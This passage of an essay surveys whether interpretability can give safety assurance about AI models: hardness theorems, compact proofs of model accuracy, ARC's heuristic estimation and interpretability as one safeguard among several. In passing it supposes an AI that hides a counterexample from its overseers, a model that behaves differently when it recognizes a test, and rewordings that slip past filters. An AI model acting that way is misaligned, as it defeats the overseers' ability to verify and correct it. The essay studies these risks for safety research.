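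The intractability claim in step 2 is true in the worst case, but not for every kind of explanation. Finding a smallest circuit is NP-hard, whereas finding a quasi-minimal one takes only a few runs. The whole network is also a perfectly faithful explanation of itself, and finding it takes no work. Assurance, however, needs an explanation from which someone can conclude that the model is safe. Proving that no input in a region produces a forbidden output is coNP-complete with or without an explanation, so the difficulty comes from requiring a guarantee rather than from interpretability specifically.

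Cryptography gives another reason for concern. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) works on explaining neural networks. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, written by one of its researchers, points out that most cryptographers believe that indistinguishability obfuscation is possible. This is a way to scramble a program so that its code reveals nothing useful beyond its inputs and outputs. If someone scrambled a network's weights like this, analysing the finished network would be hopeless. This is again a worst case, and it doesn't show that ordinary training produces scrambled networks.

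Step 3 follows for a procedure that must work on every network. But a developer needs assurance about one network, can choose how to train it, and can use a great deal of computation on it. The theorems don't rule out assurance under those conditions.

### Checking explanations proposed by another AI

Anthropic already uses AI systems to label the features it finds inside its models, and an AI might one day propose explanations of a whole model. Checking those explanations could then become the main difficulty.

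Suppose an AI claims that a model refuses every request for instructions to make a certain weapon, however it is worded. As with a claim that a set of features is sufficient, one counterexample can refute this claim if it is false, but if it is true, it may have no short proof unless NP equals coNP. A more capable AI could search for proofs faster, but it couldn't make the shortest proof any shorter.

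Particular claims may still have short proofs. In the earlier network with 40 inputs in 20 pairs, fixing the first input of every pair at 0 guarantees output 0. Checking this on every setting of the other 20 inputs takes about a million runs, but a proof that uses the hidden units takes only 20 steps, because each unit turns on only if both inputs in its pair are 1.

A developer could require the AI to supply a proof along with its explanation, and check the proof with a simple program. The AI would search for the proof, and no one would have to trust the AI. If it supplies no proof, the claim could be false, or it could be true but have only very long proofs. A search that finds no counterexamples is some evidence for the claim, but weak evidence if the AI that proposed the claim also ran the search and might have a reason to hide a counterexample.

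### Accepting averages or changing the training

One alternative is a statistical guarantee. If a million random prompts cause no failure, the failure rate is below about three in a million with 95% confidence, however large the model is. Showing that the rate is below one in a billion takes about three billion prompts without a failure. The guarantee also covers only prompts like those in the test, so it gives little assurance against an attacker's prompts or a model that behaves differently when it recognizes a test.

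Another option is to train networks to be easier to explain. Self-explaining networks are trained to explain their outputs in terms of input features, but without a proof that the explanations are sufficient. Ladner and Althoff instead retrained a replacement network for one layer of GPT-2 so that a verifier could prove a tighter limit on how far it differed from the original. Retraining lowered this limit by about 90%. Even so, only two or three of the top 20 features were guaranteed to stay active when the text was reworded.

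These proofs cover one layer at a time. The verifier starts from a region of possible inputs to that layer because it can't yet follow a set of sentences through the whole model. Retraining the replacement doesn't change the language model, so if the model is fragile, a more faithful explanation will be fragile too.

### Paying for a proof about one network

In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) tested whether understanding a network reduces the computation needed to prove something about it. They trained 151 small transformers to find the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. The models learned to pay more attention to larger numbers, about 3.4 times as much for each step up, and to copy the number that got the most attention.

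Each proof establishes a lower bound on a model's accuracy over all 16.8 million possible inputs. The table gives averages for four of the 102 proof strategies. Proof length is the number of arithmetic operations needed to compute the proof.

| Proof strategy | Operations | Proven accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Run the model on every input | 2^47, about 140 trillion | 99.92% |
| Analyse attention and copying separately | 2^25, about 34 million | 95.3% |
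| Also group small numbers and assume the worst for each group | 2^21, about 2 million | 70.2% |
| The same, with a cruder way of bounding sums | 2^21 | 34.9% |

The 34-million-operation proof checks only sequences with at most three different numbers. For the input 5, 9, 2, 7, it checks the sequences that end in 7, contain 9, and use at most one of 5 and 2. Gross and colleagues proved that if the model is correct on all of them, it is also correct on the original input.

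This makes the proof about four million times shorter, but it leaves 4.7% of inputs without a guarantee, although the models are wrong on only 0.08%. That is a large gap for a safety claim. Making the proof another 16 times shorter lowers the proven accuracy to 70%.

The bounds get looser because the proof must cover the worst case for everything the explanation leaves out. Small errors in different parts of a network usually don't add up in the most harmful way, but the proof must allow for that possibility unless someone can show why it doesn't happen. Gross and colleagues call this the main obstacle to shorter proofs. When they used a crude bound on one part of the model, the proven accuracy fell to about 0.0003%, even though that part hardly affects the model's output.

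Researchers can also use compact proofs to compare explanations, since a better explanation should give a shorter proof or a tighter bound. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) recommends compact proofs as a test of both accuracy and simplicity. *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (2024) used them to compare competing explanations of networks that combine the elements of a mathematical group, such as permutations. The more detailed explanation gave a tighter bound for the same length of proof.

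People wrote all these proofs by hand. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) outlines how to generate them automatically from a crosscoder, which describes the activity in many layers with one shared set of features. The proof bounds the crosscoder's error one layer at a time:

error after layer l ≤ K × (error after layer l − 1) + new error in layer l

Here K is the largest factor by which the layer can magnify a difference. If K is 2 in each of ten layers, an initial error of 0.01 can grow to more than 10 even if no layer adds a new error. For a small language model that writes simple stories, the method gave a meaningful bound within a single layer but not for the full model.

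### Estimates in place of proofs

ARC tries to avoid this growth of errors by using heuristic explanations instead of proofs. These explanations support estimates of how a network behaves, but the estimates can be wrong. According to ARC's *Competing with sampling* (2025), an explanation might be as large as the network and just as hard for a person to understand. An algorithm would use it to estimate, for example, how often the network would cause a catastrophe.

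Suppose a catastrophe requires three independent conditions, each with a probability of one in a million. Observing the catastrophe by random testing would take about 10^18 runs. If an explanation shows that the conditions are independent, about three million runs are enough to estimate their probabilities, and multiplying them gives the probability of the catastrophe.

ARC conjectures that every network has an explanation, not much longer than the network itself, that an estimator can use to estimate the network's average output at least as accurately as random sampling does with the same amount of computation. The estimator must not extrapolate from tested inputs to untested ones. For example, if a network has 2^n possible inputs and outputs 1 on all 100 that are tested, an estimator with no explanation would estimate the average output as 100/2^n, whereas sampling would estimate it as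 1.

This conjecture is compatible with the hardness theorems because it concerns averages. If a network with 100 binary features fails on a single input, an estimated failure rate of zero is almost exactly right, but an attacker might still find that input. A method that only matches sampling would therefore not be enough for assurance. ARC hopes to do much better than sampling on trained networks, because they have more structure to exploit. It also hopes to search for the kinds of input on which failures are most likely.

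In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) achieved this for fully connected networks with random weights. Their method calculates how the distribution of values changes from layer to layer. At a width of 256 neurons, it was about 1,000 times as efficient as sampling with two hidden layers and 10 to 100 times as efficient with four. With eight, the most detailed version did worse than sampling. In a test on rare events with four hidden layers, the method estimated probabilities near one in 570,000 with a typical error below 30%, using about as much computation as 5,695 samples, which would usually include no such event.

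These networks were untrained, so they contained no learned behaviour to explain. An earlier ARC project, described in the 2025 talk *Low probability estimation*, did study small transformers with one to four layers, and methods that used the models' internals beat simple sampling there too. For trained networks, ARC now plans to build the explanation during training, recording each new structure as it forms. This would also avoid having to analyse weights that might be scrambled. If explaining a model took as long as training it, the total time would only double. But ARC's researcher says they do not yet fully understand a single non-trivial example of this step.

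In *Returning to ARC* (2026), Paul Christiano, ARC's executive director, considers it very likely that good explanations of network behaviour exist. He gives less than even odds that finding them is not much harder than training the network, and about a 10% chance that ARC achieves its most ambitious goals before AI makes its work obsolete. The hardness theorems bear mainly on how hard explanations are to find, but they don't settle that question, because an algorithm with access to the training process has information that the theorems don't assume.

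### Interpretability as one layer of evidence

Christiano wants explanations strong enough to train a model against. He also values interpretability that can only detect problems, but warns that developers who find a misaligned model may have no good way to fix it. Amodei says interpretability is "not an all-or-nothing matter", since each advance makes it easier to diagnose problems. His plan also relies on other methods, so an interpretability tool that sometimes fails could still be useful in it.

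Such a tool adds less if it fails on the same inputs as the other safeguards. Two checks that each miss one dangerous request in ten will together miss one in a hundred only if their failures are independent. A rewording that changes a model's features might also get past a text filter, in which case the second check would add little.

It is also easier to find a danger with partial understanding than to rule one out. One confirmed flaw can justify delaying a release, but finding none is reassuring only if the search would probably have found a flaw that was there. Researchers can measure how often a search succeeds by planting flaws, at least of the kinds they think to plant. Coverage of the concepts inside models was still low in 2025. Anthropic had found about 30 million features in one medium-sized model, and Amodei thought that even a small model might contain a billion or more concepts.
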